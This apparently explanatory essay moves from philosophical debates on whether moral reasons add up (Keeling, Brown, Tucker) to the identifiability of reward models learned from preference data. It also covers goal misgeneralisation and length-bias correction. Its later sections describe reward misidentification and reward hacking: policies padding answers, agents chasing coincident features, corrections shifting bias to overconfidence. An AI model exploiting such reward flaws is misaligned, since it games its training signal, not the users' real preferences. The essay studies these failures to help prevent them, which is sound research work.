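The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that two features each add 1 to a response's score, wherever they occur. Against a plain response with neither feature, a response with one feature has a 73% chance of winning and a response with both has an 88% chance. The interaction is 0 in scores but 88 − 73 − 73 + 50 = −8 in percentage points. The rule (1 + a)(1 + b) has an interaction of 1, but taking logarithms reduces it to 0. Whether features add or multiply is therefore partly a question of units. A change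 in the sign of a feature's effect is more robust, because it survives any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order.

The four cases must also differ only in a and b. The cousins and the mountain rescue give two contrasts between doing and allowing harm, but the settings differ in motive, family ties and the number of lives at stake. Even if both verdicts are right, we can't tell from them which of these differences matters.

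A clean set of four cases shows only whether b alters the effect of a while everything else stays the same. A third factor could change the answer. Ten factors that are each either present or absent give 45 pairs to check and 1,024 possible combinations. When factors come in degrees, comparisons can also miss an exception at a value they don't test. Lechler describes a rule that adds the weights of two reasons but also subtracts 500 from the total when the first weighs exactly 10. Comparisons with the first weight at 0, 5 and 9 would fit plain addition perfectly.

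### Verdicts that no weights can reproduce

So far each case has had a numerical value, but a moral judgement is often only a verdict on whether one ought to act. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, asks which patterns of verdicts a sum of weights can produce. In his model, each factor x has the value 1 if it obtains and −1 if it does not. Each factor also has a weight w, positive if the factor counts for the act and negative if it counts against. One ought to act if the sum of w·x over all factors is above zero (the strict threshold) or, in another version, at least zero (the weak threshold).

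One pattern that this model cannot produce is "exactly one of two". In Keeling's example, a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth has a switch in London and a switch in Chicago, and goes off if and only if the two are in opposite positions. Both are now up. Two villains, neither of whom knows about the other, each plan to flip one switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, but not if both do or neither does. With the weak threshold, the weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

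- both get through: w₁ + w₂ < 0
- only the London villain does: w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0
- only the Chicago villain does: −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- neither does: −w₁ − w₂ < 0

Adding the first condition to the last gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist. With the strict threshold, the two middle conditions contradict each other instead. Keeling notes that this limit is well known in machine learning. If we plot the four cases as the corners of a square, no straight line separates the two that call for panic from the two that do not. Adding one interaction term solves the problem, because −x₁·x₂ is positive in exactly the cases where we ought to panic.

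Keeling does not think the bomb example refutes additivity. An additivist can say that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off. Alternatively, they can say that the villains' success is only a derivative reason and that addition applies to ultimate reasons.

He makes the same concession about an example from John Horty. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because heat is less unpleasant in the rain. Keeling models this as a case in which one ought to run if it is both hot and raining or neither, and shows that no weights fit. But Horty's example does not imply that one ought to run when it is both hot and raining. Suppose that heat alone counts −3, rain alone −3 and the two together −2. One should then stay at home in all three cases, and Keeling's model can reproduce those verdicts with weights of −1 each for heat and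 rain and the strict threshold. The strengths are still not additive, because their interaction is −2 + 3 + 3 + 0, or 4. Rain counts 3 against running on a cool day and 1 in favour on a hot one, a reversal that the verdicts alone do not show.

### "At least one" and "both"

Keeling's main argument uses patterns that look ordinary. In a *conjunctive* case, one ought to act only if two factors are both present. For example, if you are meeting a secret agent in a pub and were told she would have a grey trenchcoat and a badge, you should believe that a woman there is the agent only if she has both. In a *disjunctive* case, either factor is enough. If you need baked beans and a purple scarf, you should go into a shop that sells either.

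The additive model can handle disjunctive cases or conjunctive cases, but not both. When only one of the two factors obtains, the total is w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁, depending on which one it is. Both totals must pass the threshold in a disjunctive case, and both must fail it in a conjunctive case. Since the totals are equal and opposite, they cannot both be above zero or both below it. They can both be zero, in which case they pass the weak threshold and fail the strict one. An additivist who keeps to one threshold must therefore deny either that two sufficient reasons can ever occur together or that two insufficient reasons can ever be enough together. Keeling argues that the first denial is hard to explain if reasons do not interfere with one another, and that the second makes addition pointless.

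The result depends on the choice to count absence as −1 and set the threshold at zero. The table shows what happens when these choices change and the weights may differ between cases.

| Value of an absent factor | One ought to act if the total is | Disjunctive cases | Conjunctive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | above 0 | no | yes |
| −1 | at least 0 | yes | no |
| −1 | above some other fixed number | only if that number is negative | only if that number is positive |
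| 0 | above 0 | yes | no |
| 0 | at least 0 | no | no |
| 0 | above 1 | yes | yes |

Counting an absent factor as 0 is plausible, since not having promised to do something is not normally a reason against doing it. Keeling shows that this change alone does not help, because two weights that are not above zero cannot add up to more than zero. Moving the threshold alone does not help either, but making both changes does. With absence at 0 and a threshold of 1, two factors that weigh 1.5 each make a disjunctive case, and two that weigh 0.75 each make a conjunctive one.

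Keeling acknowledges in a footnote that a threshold other than zero solves the problem when absence counts as 0, but he objects that such a threshold acts as an extra reason, tilting the verdict without matching anything that people notice when they deliberate. For beliefs, at least, the threshold does match something, namely how likely the conclusion was before any clues. Most women in pubs are not secret agents. If the odds that this one is the agent start at 1 to 20, and each clue multiplies them by 10, then one clue leaves them at 1 to 2 and two clues raise them to 5 to 1. (This ignores what a missing clue would show.) Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the starting odds set the threshold, and they make this case conjunctive. If they had been 1 to 4, one clue would have been enough. Keeling sees no obvious reason to think that background considerations tilt his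 examples, but in the pub example the rarity of secret agents is such a reason.

In Keeling's harder examples, the same two reasons appear in both kinds of case. A witness in court should say that he saw the defendant plotting against the state only if that would be both honest and just. In the other example, your friend is in tears over a low exam mark, and you know that the mark is yours and that the examiner refuses to correct the mix-up. Telling your friend would be both honest and just, and Keeling thinks either reason would be enough. If honesty and justice have the same weights in both cases, no single threshold gives both verdicts. An additivist could let the threshold vary, but would then have to explain what sets it. It cannot depend on whether the case is conjunctive or disjunctive, because that is a fact about what one ought to do, which the threshold is supposed to explain. Replacing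 precise weights with ranges does not help, because Keeling proves that the model gets the disjunctive cases wrong if one ought to act only when every weight in the range favours it, and the conjunctive cases wrong if a single favourable set of weights is enough.

The remaining way to avoid Keeling's argument is to let the weights vary from case to case. The argument therefore counts most strongly against a model that combines addition, fixed weights and a fixed threshold, which is also the combination that would let someone measure a factor once and use the result everywhere.

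Thresholds also affect contrast arguments because a factor can matter without changing the verdict. If a shop sells beans, learning that it also sells scarves doesn't change whether you should go in. Similarly, Smith and Jones may both be so far past the threshold for wickedness that a real difference between killing and letting die no longer shows. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's comparison to two different wines, which may taste the same once someone has mixed green persimmon juice into both.

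### Two defences of additivity

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Campbell Brown (2020) argues that philosophers have blamed additivity for a mistake about what the parts are. His example, taken from Graham Oddie, is Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. This seems to rule out adding a value for happiness to a value for virtue. Brown replies that the rule "the value of X and Y together is the value of X plus the value of Y" is absurd anyway, because it counts twice whatever X and Y share. If Y is the same thing as X, the rule makes the value of X equal to twice itself, so everything has a value of zero.

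His corrected rule adds to the value of X only the part of Y that X does not already include, which is the proposition "not X, or Y". For a virtuous person, happiness then contributes the value of "vicious or happy", and for a vicious person it contributes the value of "virtuous or happy". These are different propositions and can have different values. Suppose the values are as follows:

| Person | Value of the character | Value added by being happy | Value added by being unhappy | Total if happy | Total if unhappy |
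|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Vicious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every total is a sum, yet being happy rather than unhappy raises the total by 2 if the person is virtuous and lowers it by 1 if the person is vicious. Brown shows that almost any set of totals can be written as sums in this way. Additivity, properly defined, therefore constrains very little how good whole situations can be. It matters only where the parts could exist on their own, as a bicycle pedal can and "vicious or happy" cannot.

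This answers the charge that additivity is absurd, but it doesn't support contrast arguments. The interaction in the table is still 2 − 0 − 0 + 1, or 3, and someone who had met only virtuous people would still be wrong about vicious people. Brown suggests that Kagan's fallacy should be called the "Naive Additive Fallacy". In *The Composition of Reasons* (2013), he reverses the usual order of explanation by making the weights of the parts of a complete set of reasons depend on the weight of the whole set. On that view, one would have to judge the four cells before assigning a value to either factor.

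Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, keeps the familiar picture of weighing reasons on a pair of scales, but context fixes each reason's weight before the weights are added. A reason has a *default* weight, considered apart from any context, and an *embedded* weight, which is its weight in a particular case. Only embedded weights go on the scale. Tucker also excludes redundant weights, since including them would be like adding the weight of a phone's processor to the weight of the whole phone.

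Suppose helping Bert or Ernie counts 10 in favour of an act when only one of them can benefit, but helping both counts 18 rather than 20. The weights seem not to add up. Tucker explains the difference as a change in the weights, so that each might count 9 when both can benefit. This use of holism protects addition from the apparent counterexample by treating it as another case in which weight depends on context. The same explanation applies to the apology, whose embedded weight depends on whether the mistake was real.

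However, a contrast does not measure a benefit's embedded weight. If Ernie drops out, the total falls by 8, from 18 to 10, although his benefit was contributing 9, because his absence also raises the weight of Bert's benefit from 9 to 10. Dalia Drai objects that a view like Tucker's has no principled way to assign default weights. Tucker answers that one can work backwards from judgements about which acts are permissible, as scientists infer hidden quantities from what they observe. That method needs judgements from a range of contexts. Someone who knew only that each benefit counts 10 on its own, and that embedded weights always add, could not predict the total of 18, because that also depends on how much each benefit counts in the presence of the other.

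## What preference data can and cannot settle

If two scoring rules predict the same labels for every comparison used to train a reward model, those comparisons cannot determine which rule is right, however many there are. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A feature's valence in a new context is identifiable only if the data include that context or an assumption links that context to those in the data.

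### What a comparison identifies

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that comparisons can identify only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, because the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. If a share p of judges prefers A to B, the gap is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1 when p is 0.73.

Disagreement between judges makes it possible to estimate the size of the reward gap between two responses. If 73% of judges prefer A to B and 88% prefer A to C, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A's reward about 1 above B's and 2 above C's. If everyone had preferred A both times, the votes would have shown only that A is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons of this kind determine more about a reward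 than error-free ones do. Their result depends on the formula describing the noise correctly. If 27% of judges prefer B because they hold different values, the gap of 1 reflects the make-up of the panel rather than how close the two responses are.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a reward model could ignore the prompt only if the prompt's effect were additive, since anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels out when they are compared. They think this is rare. In their example, people want summaries to be more concise than creative writing. As an illustration, let conciseness c run from 0 to 1, and let the score be −(c − 0.8)² for a summary and −(c − 0.4)² for a story. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 then raises the summary's score by 0.08 and lowers the story's by the same amount. Comparisons between summaries would identify the effect on the summary's score but not the effect on the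 story's.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose that in every training comparison one response admits a real error and apologises for it, while the other does neither, and that 73% of judges prefer the first. A developer fits a score with one weight for admitting a real error and another for apologising. The data require only that the two weights add up to 1, so all of the following pairs fit equally well:

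| Weight for admitting a real error | Weight for apologising | Score with both | Score for an apology without an error | Score for an admission without an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The three pairs have the same loss on the training data and on any test set built the same way. Their predictions differ when a user wrongly insists that the assistant's sum is mistaken and the assistant apologises. The first pair predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the apologetic reply to the same reply without the apology, the second predicts 50%, and the third predicts 27%. No number of further comparisons of the original kind would distinguish the pairs, but asking 100 judges to compare these two replies probably would.

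One comparison that separates the two features is enough here because their weights simply add, and the sum is already known. If the features may interact, the score needs a third weight for the combination, and the training data fix only the total of all three. For example, the earlier standard, on which an apology adds 1 after a real error and subtracts 1 otherwise, also fits these data, with weights of 0 for the admission, −1 for the apology and 2 for the combination. This standard and the last row of the table give the same score to an apology without an error. They differ only on an admission without an apology, which scores 0 under this standard and 2 under the last row. If the features may interact, the data must therefore fill all four cells of the two-by-two test.

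A neural network can represent any of these rules, including the one with the interaction, but the data lacks the comparisons needed to distinguish them. Replacing a simple reward model with a larger network therefore does not solve the problem, and if anything it increases the number of rules that fit.

### Which features to separate

No one can collect enough preference data to separate the effects of every combination of many features. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations. To check each feature alone and each pair, a designer could compare 210 kinds of response with a plain one that has none of the features. At 100 judges per comparison, that takes 21,000 labels, which a serious project could collect. Checking every combination would take about 105 million labels.

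The smaller plan covers only one kind of prompt and cannot detect an interaction among three features. With 100 judges, each estimated gap has a standard error of at least 0.2. An interaction combines three such gaps, so its standard error is at least 0.35. That is precise enough to detect the apology's reversal, which is an interaction of 2 between admitting a real error and apologising, but not an interaction of 0.3.

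The feature pairs most worth separating are those that nearly always occur together in the existing data but will occur separately in use. A designer can look for them before paying for any labels, by counting how often each feature occurs without the other in the training set and in a sample of the expected traffic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give two likely examples. Questions about work tend to get formal answers, so tone coincides with topic, and complete answers tend to be long, so few are both complete and concise. To separate tone from topic, the designer would commission informal answers to work questions and formal answers to casual ones.

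To identify which of these pairs might reverse the preference, the designer has to ask why people like the feature and then choose cases where that reason is absent, because counting pairs will not identify them. People welcome an apology because something went wrong, so the informative case is one where nothing went wrong. If people like detail because short answers leave out important qualifications, the informative case is a question that needs no qualifications.

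### Causal assumptions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference data as the record of an experiment, in which the prompt and its two responses are the treatment and the label is the outcome. They list three assumptions under which the observed frequencies of labels also show what people would prefer if someone deliberately changed a response:

- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the one that the judge would give to that prompt and pair.
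- *Unconfoundedness*: no unobserved factor influences both what a judge sees and what the judge prefers.
- *Positivity*: every prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, because almost none of the possible texts will ever appear. Two assumptions about features therefore replace it. *Latent sufficiency* holds if a limited set of features determines the reward, and *latent positivity* holds if every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. The data on admissions and apologies violate latent positivity, because two of the four combinations never occur.

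Unconfoundedness fails easily when the users who write the prompts also judge the answers. Doctors ask more technical medical questions than other people do, and may also prefer technical answers. Their votes would favour jargon on such questions, but a patient who asked the same question might dislike it.

To measure how poor overlap affects accuracy, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed the preference labels from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and hid the scores from the reward model. They then varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data from 0 to 0.9. Across that range, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation as the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to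 67.6%, while accuracy on examples with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. In the experiment, models trained at a correlation of 0.6 scored 67.8% on familiar examples and 59.7% on reversed ones, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed a loss of eight points. The true rule was a weighted sum, which a large network can easily represent, and unlimited data would have identified it because the correlation was never perfect. The loss occurred because the training sets had too few examples in which the two qualities diverged.

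A second experiment removed the overlap entirely. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of comparisons, one group of judges rated helpfulness on ordinary requests and another rated harmlessness on provocative ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added artificial labels for what the helpfulness judges would have preferred on the provocative prompts. When the training data paired each objective only with its own kind of prompt, all three of their model designs scored just under 55% on the swapped pairings, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as they mixed the prompts. They conclude that changing the architecture has inherent limits, and that developers should control the relevant factors during data collection. They also note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since data from several environments can sometimes identify a reward under weaker ones.

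### Margin and connectivity

Identifiability concerns unlimited data, but developers have only a finite amount. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out how well a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons will rank new pairs. The answer depends on two quantities besides the amount of data.

The *margin* of a pair is the gap between the true scores of its two responses. A reward model ranks the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. For example, a model with an error of 0.6 will still correctly rank a pair with a margin of 1, but it may reverse a pair with a margin of 0.3.

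*Connectivity* measures how well the training comparisons reveal disagreements between scoring rules that matter in use. It is the smallest value of a ratio over any two scoring rules, f and g, that the model could learn. The numerator is the average squared difference between the score gaps that f and g assign to the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g across the responses to a prompt in use, averaged over prompts. Connectivity is low if two of these rules nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree about the responses that the model will score in use.

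In the apology example it is zero, because the weight pairs agree on all the training data. Now suppose that a share p of the training comparisons sets an apology without an error against a plain reply, and that in use half the replies are of each of these kinds. For the model with two weights, connectivity then works out at 4p. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the gaps is at most proportional to 1 divided by the connectivity, so raising p from 1% to 5% cuts this limit to a fifth. Their guarantee for accuracy combines both quantities. For any threshold k,

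accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C / (k² · connectivity),

where D is a constant and C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the number of comparisons.

The idea was tested with four reward models, each trained on 10,000 comparisons from a different public preference dataset. Each model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four were then scored on how well they ranked the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which another reward model had relabelled. The figures are averages over five runs.

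| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but is more accurate than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety and connect poorly to the general requests in the test. UltraFeedback is the most accurate, with less connectivity than SHP but a larger margin. These results fit the theory, but there are only four datasets, and one comes from the same source as the test. PKU-SafeRLHF is also slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of the connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. In the group's synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, so connectivity is more useful for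 rejecting a dataset than for choosing one.

Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the Bradley-Terry formula may not suit data in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one. This matters to a designer who separates features by, for example, adding an apology to an existing reply. However, their condition for the formula to fit concerns only the probability of each label given the pair. If judges label the edited pairs and the formula describes their votes, the designer can choose the pairs in any way. The problem arises when the designer skips the judges and always labels the edited version the winner, because then no finite reward gap fits the labels best.

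### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Researchers can also infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They have studied how these rewards transfer to new environments in more detail than for rewards learned from comparisons, and the same identification problem appears.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a pair of rewards that can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. The first gives 1 for an action if it ends in place A and 0.5 if it ends in place B, and the second reverses these values. If the action leads to each place half the time, it is worth 0.75 on average under both rewards, so an expert with a safe alternative worth 0.7 would choose the action under either. If the action always led to B in a new environment, it would be worth 0.5 under the first reward and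 1 under the second, and the expert would prefer it to the safe alternative only under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. Where actions have different effects in the new environment, the expert's behaviour places essentially no constraint on the average reward for those actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the negative result to a wide class of models of expert behaviour, and to experts who discount future rewards at a different rate. Transfer is trivial when only the starting point changes.

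Comparisons are a better source in this respect, because judges can directly compare ending in A with ending in B. According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every step that is possible in the training environment, but not for steps that only become possible later.

Watching experts in two environments can also help, but the environments must differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a world with two states, one of which is rewarding. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next, and in the second they have a tiny effect. The negative of the true reward then fits both experts' behaviour almost perfectly, since neither could do much to reach the rewarding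 state. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the negative reward leaves the rewarding state whenever it can. Under an earlier criterion, which assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' behaviour, the first two environments count as different enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this criterion with a graded measure of how different two environments are, and prove that a reward recovered from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any environment.

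The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), studies how to choose environments when each demonstration is expensive. Its method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour somewhere in the set. On 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling did with 100. The advantage was small when the environments were all about equally different from one another, and it vanished when they all gave the same information about the reward. The experts were simulated and the environments tiny, so the figures may not carry over to real tasks.

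The method often picked mazes that had no solution. Since the simulated expert couldn't reach any goal, it wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally. Prompts in which the assistant has nothing to apologise for could be informative in a similar way. Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. More demonstrations reduce the first part. The second comes from aspects of the reward that no available environment reveals, so only a different set of environments can reduce it.

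### What decides between features that coincide

When several rules fit the data, the learner's *inductive bias* determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is everything besides the data that makes some rules more likely to be learned than others. In the two-weight model, for example, if both weights start at 0, every training step changes them equally because the two features always occur together. Both weights end at 0.5, so an apology without an error scores 0.5.

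Suppose the network represents an apology as 2 and a real error as 1, for instance because the words "I'm sorry" are easier to detect than a mistake in a sum. The apology's weight then changes twice as fast and has twice the effect, so the apology ends up contributing 0.8 of the total and the error 0.2. Or earlier training may already have given the apology a score of 1. The model then fits the new data from the start, and the real error never gains any weight.

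In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons per task. In one task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favour moving forward, so it gave high scores to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the head. It predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward.

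The other line of research concerns *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something that coincided with it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game that rewards them for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing by colour rather than shape.

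Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically studied which features agents favour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with a single goal and others with one goal followed by another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had not required this. Excluding near ties, a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

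Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and limited how much the others gained. For example, an agent trained first on another red object and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Being red was already enough to make the new goal attractive, just as an apology that scores 1 leaves nothing for the real error to explain.

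Brown and Young turned these patterns into a predictive method called *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent's preferences as ten numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. A fitted table, the same for all agents, sets how quickly the agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. If all values start at zero, the table implies that training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25%. Across an enlarged set of 298 agents, the method predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when the calculation left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

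A version of the method that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young used one type of network, one kind of task and a single run per agent. Their finding about shape also conflicts with the yellow gem result, which suggests that the dominant feature depends on the objects and the network. A designer cannot assume that the same feature will dominate in another system.

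These were agents, but reward models also carry over tendencies from earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. The researchers scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even between models that shared the same preference data and training procedure, and the researchers traced it to the original language models. Inherited tendencies can affect scores most on answers unlike those compared in training, and one-word answers are unlike most of them.

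Sometimes a few separating cases are enough to overcome such a bias. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. Other biases are harder to overcome. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

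## Training a reward model to disregard features that should not count

When the training comparisons don't show whether people like a feature or only something that goes with it, the reward model's inductive bias determines which one the model learns to reward. Developers can try to influence this by changing the training. Most of this work concerns *spurious* features, which predict preference in the training data but are not what people prefer. The usual examples are length and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

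Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used about 700,000 public comparisons in *RRM*, and the longer response was preferred in roughly 60% of them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) also found that judges comparing answers about clinical cases often favoured a longer answer that was no better on the qualities that matter for safety.

The remedies differ in what a developer must know or provide beforehand. Some require the developer to identify the spurious feature, and others require rewritten responses or data sorted into labelled groups. The most ambitious need only the preference comparisons.

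### When the developer can name the feature

The simplest way to correct length bias is to subtract a penalty from the reward model's score, such as a fixed number of points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) instead estimates the bias from a batch of scored responses and corrects for it without retraining the reward model.

Other methods act during training. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the developer uses only the second as the reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a loss term that discourages the reward model from depending on length, and reports better results than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

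Evaluators make similar corrections when they rank chatbots. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) explains that some benchmarks fit a regression that predicts preference partly from length, then remove the length term. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this for several presentation features in votes on a French chatbot site, but warns that the adjusted results do not measure skill alone.

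*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) applies a more elaborate kind of regression called double machine learning. The method uses any machine-learning model to predict both quality and preference from length, then measures how the errors of the two predictions are related. This gives an estimate of how much quality matters after allowing for length. In the paper's simulation, a hidden variable raises both the quality of a response and its length. Preference depends only on quality, but the reward model has only a noisy measure of quality. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so a policy could raise its score by padding. Double machine learning reduces the weight to about 0, its true value.

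Error in measuring quality can put unwanted weight on length. Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, preference is twice the quality plus noise, and the measure of quality has an error with a variance of 0.5. Ordinary regression then gives measured quality a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4, because length helps predict the quality that the measure missed. With a perfect measure, the weights would be 2 and 0.

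However, if all the variables are normally distributed, the data would look the same if the measure were perfect and people really gave quality a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. The data therefore cannot show that length is worthless. Fokoué's method adjusts for length and then leaves it out of the score, so length's zero weight reflects a decision to treat it as spurious. That decision was correct here because Fokoué designed the simulation with length as a spurious feature.

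Even when length is spurious, removing its influence can create another problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model to score highly on a public reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the responses as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

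Ordinary tests can miss this failure. A common way to remove a feature is to estimate how strongly the score depends on it across a test set, then subtract that amount. The same test set will then show no dependence on the feature, even if the score still depends on it in the responses the policy later produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on such a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the true rewards are known. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

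A correction can also increase bias in a reward model that has already been corrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models that had already been trained against length bias. In one test, the rank correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

### Length that the user asked for

Someone who asks for a detailed explanation wants a longer answer than someone who asks for a quick one. Treating length as spurious everywhere ignores this difference, because it assumes that length is neither good nor bad in any context. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that part of the correlation between length and preference may be genuine, since users sometimes ask for longer responses and people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones.

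Suppose a longer version of an answer is worth 1 point more than a shorter one when the user asks for detail, which happens in 20% of prompts, and the two are worth the same otherwise. Judges are also biased toward length and always add 0.5 points to the longer version. The table shows how much credit the longer version gets under different corrections.

| | User asks for detail | Other prompts |
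|---|---|---|
| What the longer version is really worth | 1 | 0 |
| What the judges' votes imply | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After subtracting the average effect (0.7) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| After removing all dependence on length | 0 | 0 |
| After subtracting only the bias (0.5) | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting the average effect gives length too little credit where users want it and penalises it everywhere else. Subtracting only the bias gives the right result, but the developer has to know how large the bias is. The developer can't work this out from the votes alone, because the votes would be the same if length were really worth 1.5 and 0.5.

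Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious for a particular set of cases if changing it, with the prompt and the other features held fixed, does not change the expected true reward. Length could be spurious on a set of quick factual questions, but not on one that includes requests for detail. Under this definition, finding that length is spurious on one set does not justify removing its effect from the scores of prompts unlike those in that set.

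### Swapped prompts and rewritten responses

Liu and colleagues target only *artifacts*, which they define as properties of the two responses that affect the label regardless of the prompt. In the table, the artifact is the bias of 0.5. Length that the user asked for is not an artifact, because its value depends on the prompt. This answers the objection about requests for detail, provided that their method removes only artifacts.

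The method, called RRM, pairs prompts with responses written for other prompts and labels the new comparisons by rule. If only one of the two responses was written for the prompt, that response wins. If neither was, they tie. A long response written for another prompt now loses to any response written for this one, so length predicts the label poorly across the enlarged dataset. The method yields 14 new comparisons for each original. The researchers took a random half of these and kept only those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong. Including the originals, the final dataset had 2.4 million comparisons.

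On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, RRM raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. It gained 14 points on the harder of the two conversation categories but lost 4 points on reasoning. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the chosen responses averaged 1,770 characters with RRM, compared with 2,992 with the ordinary model.

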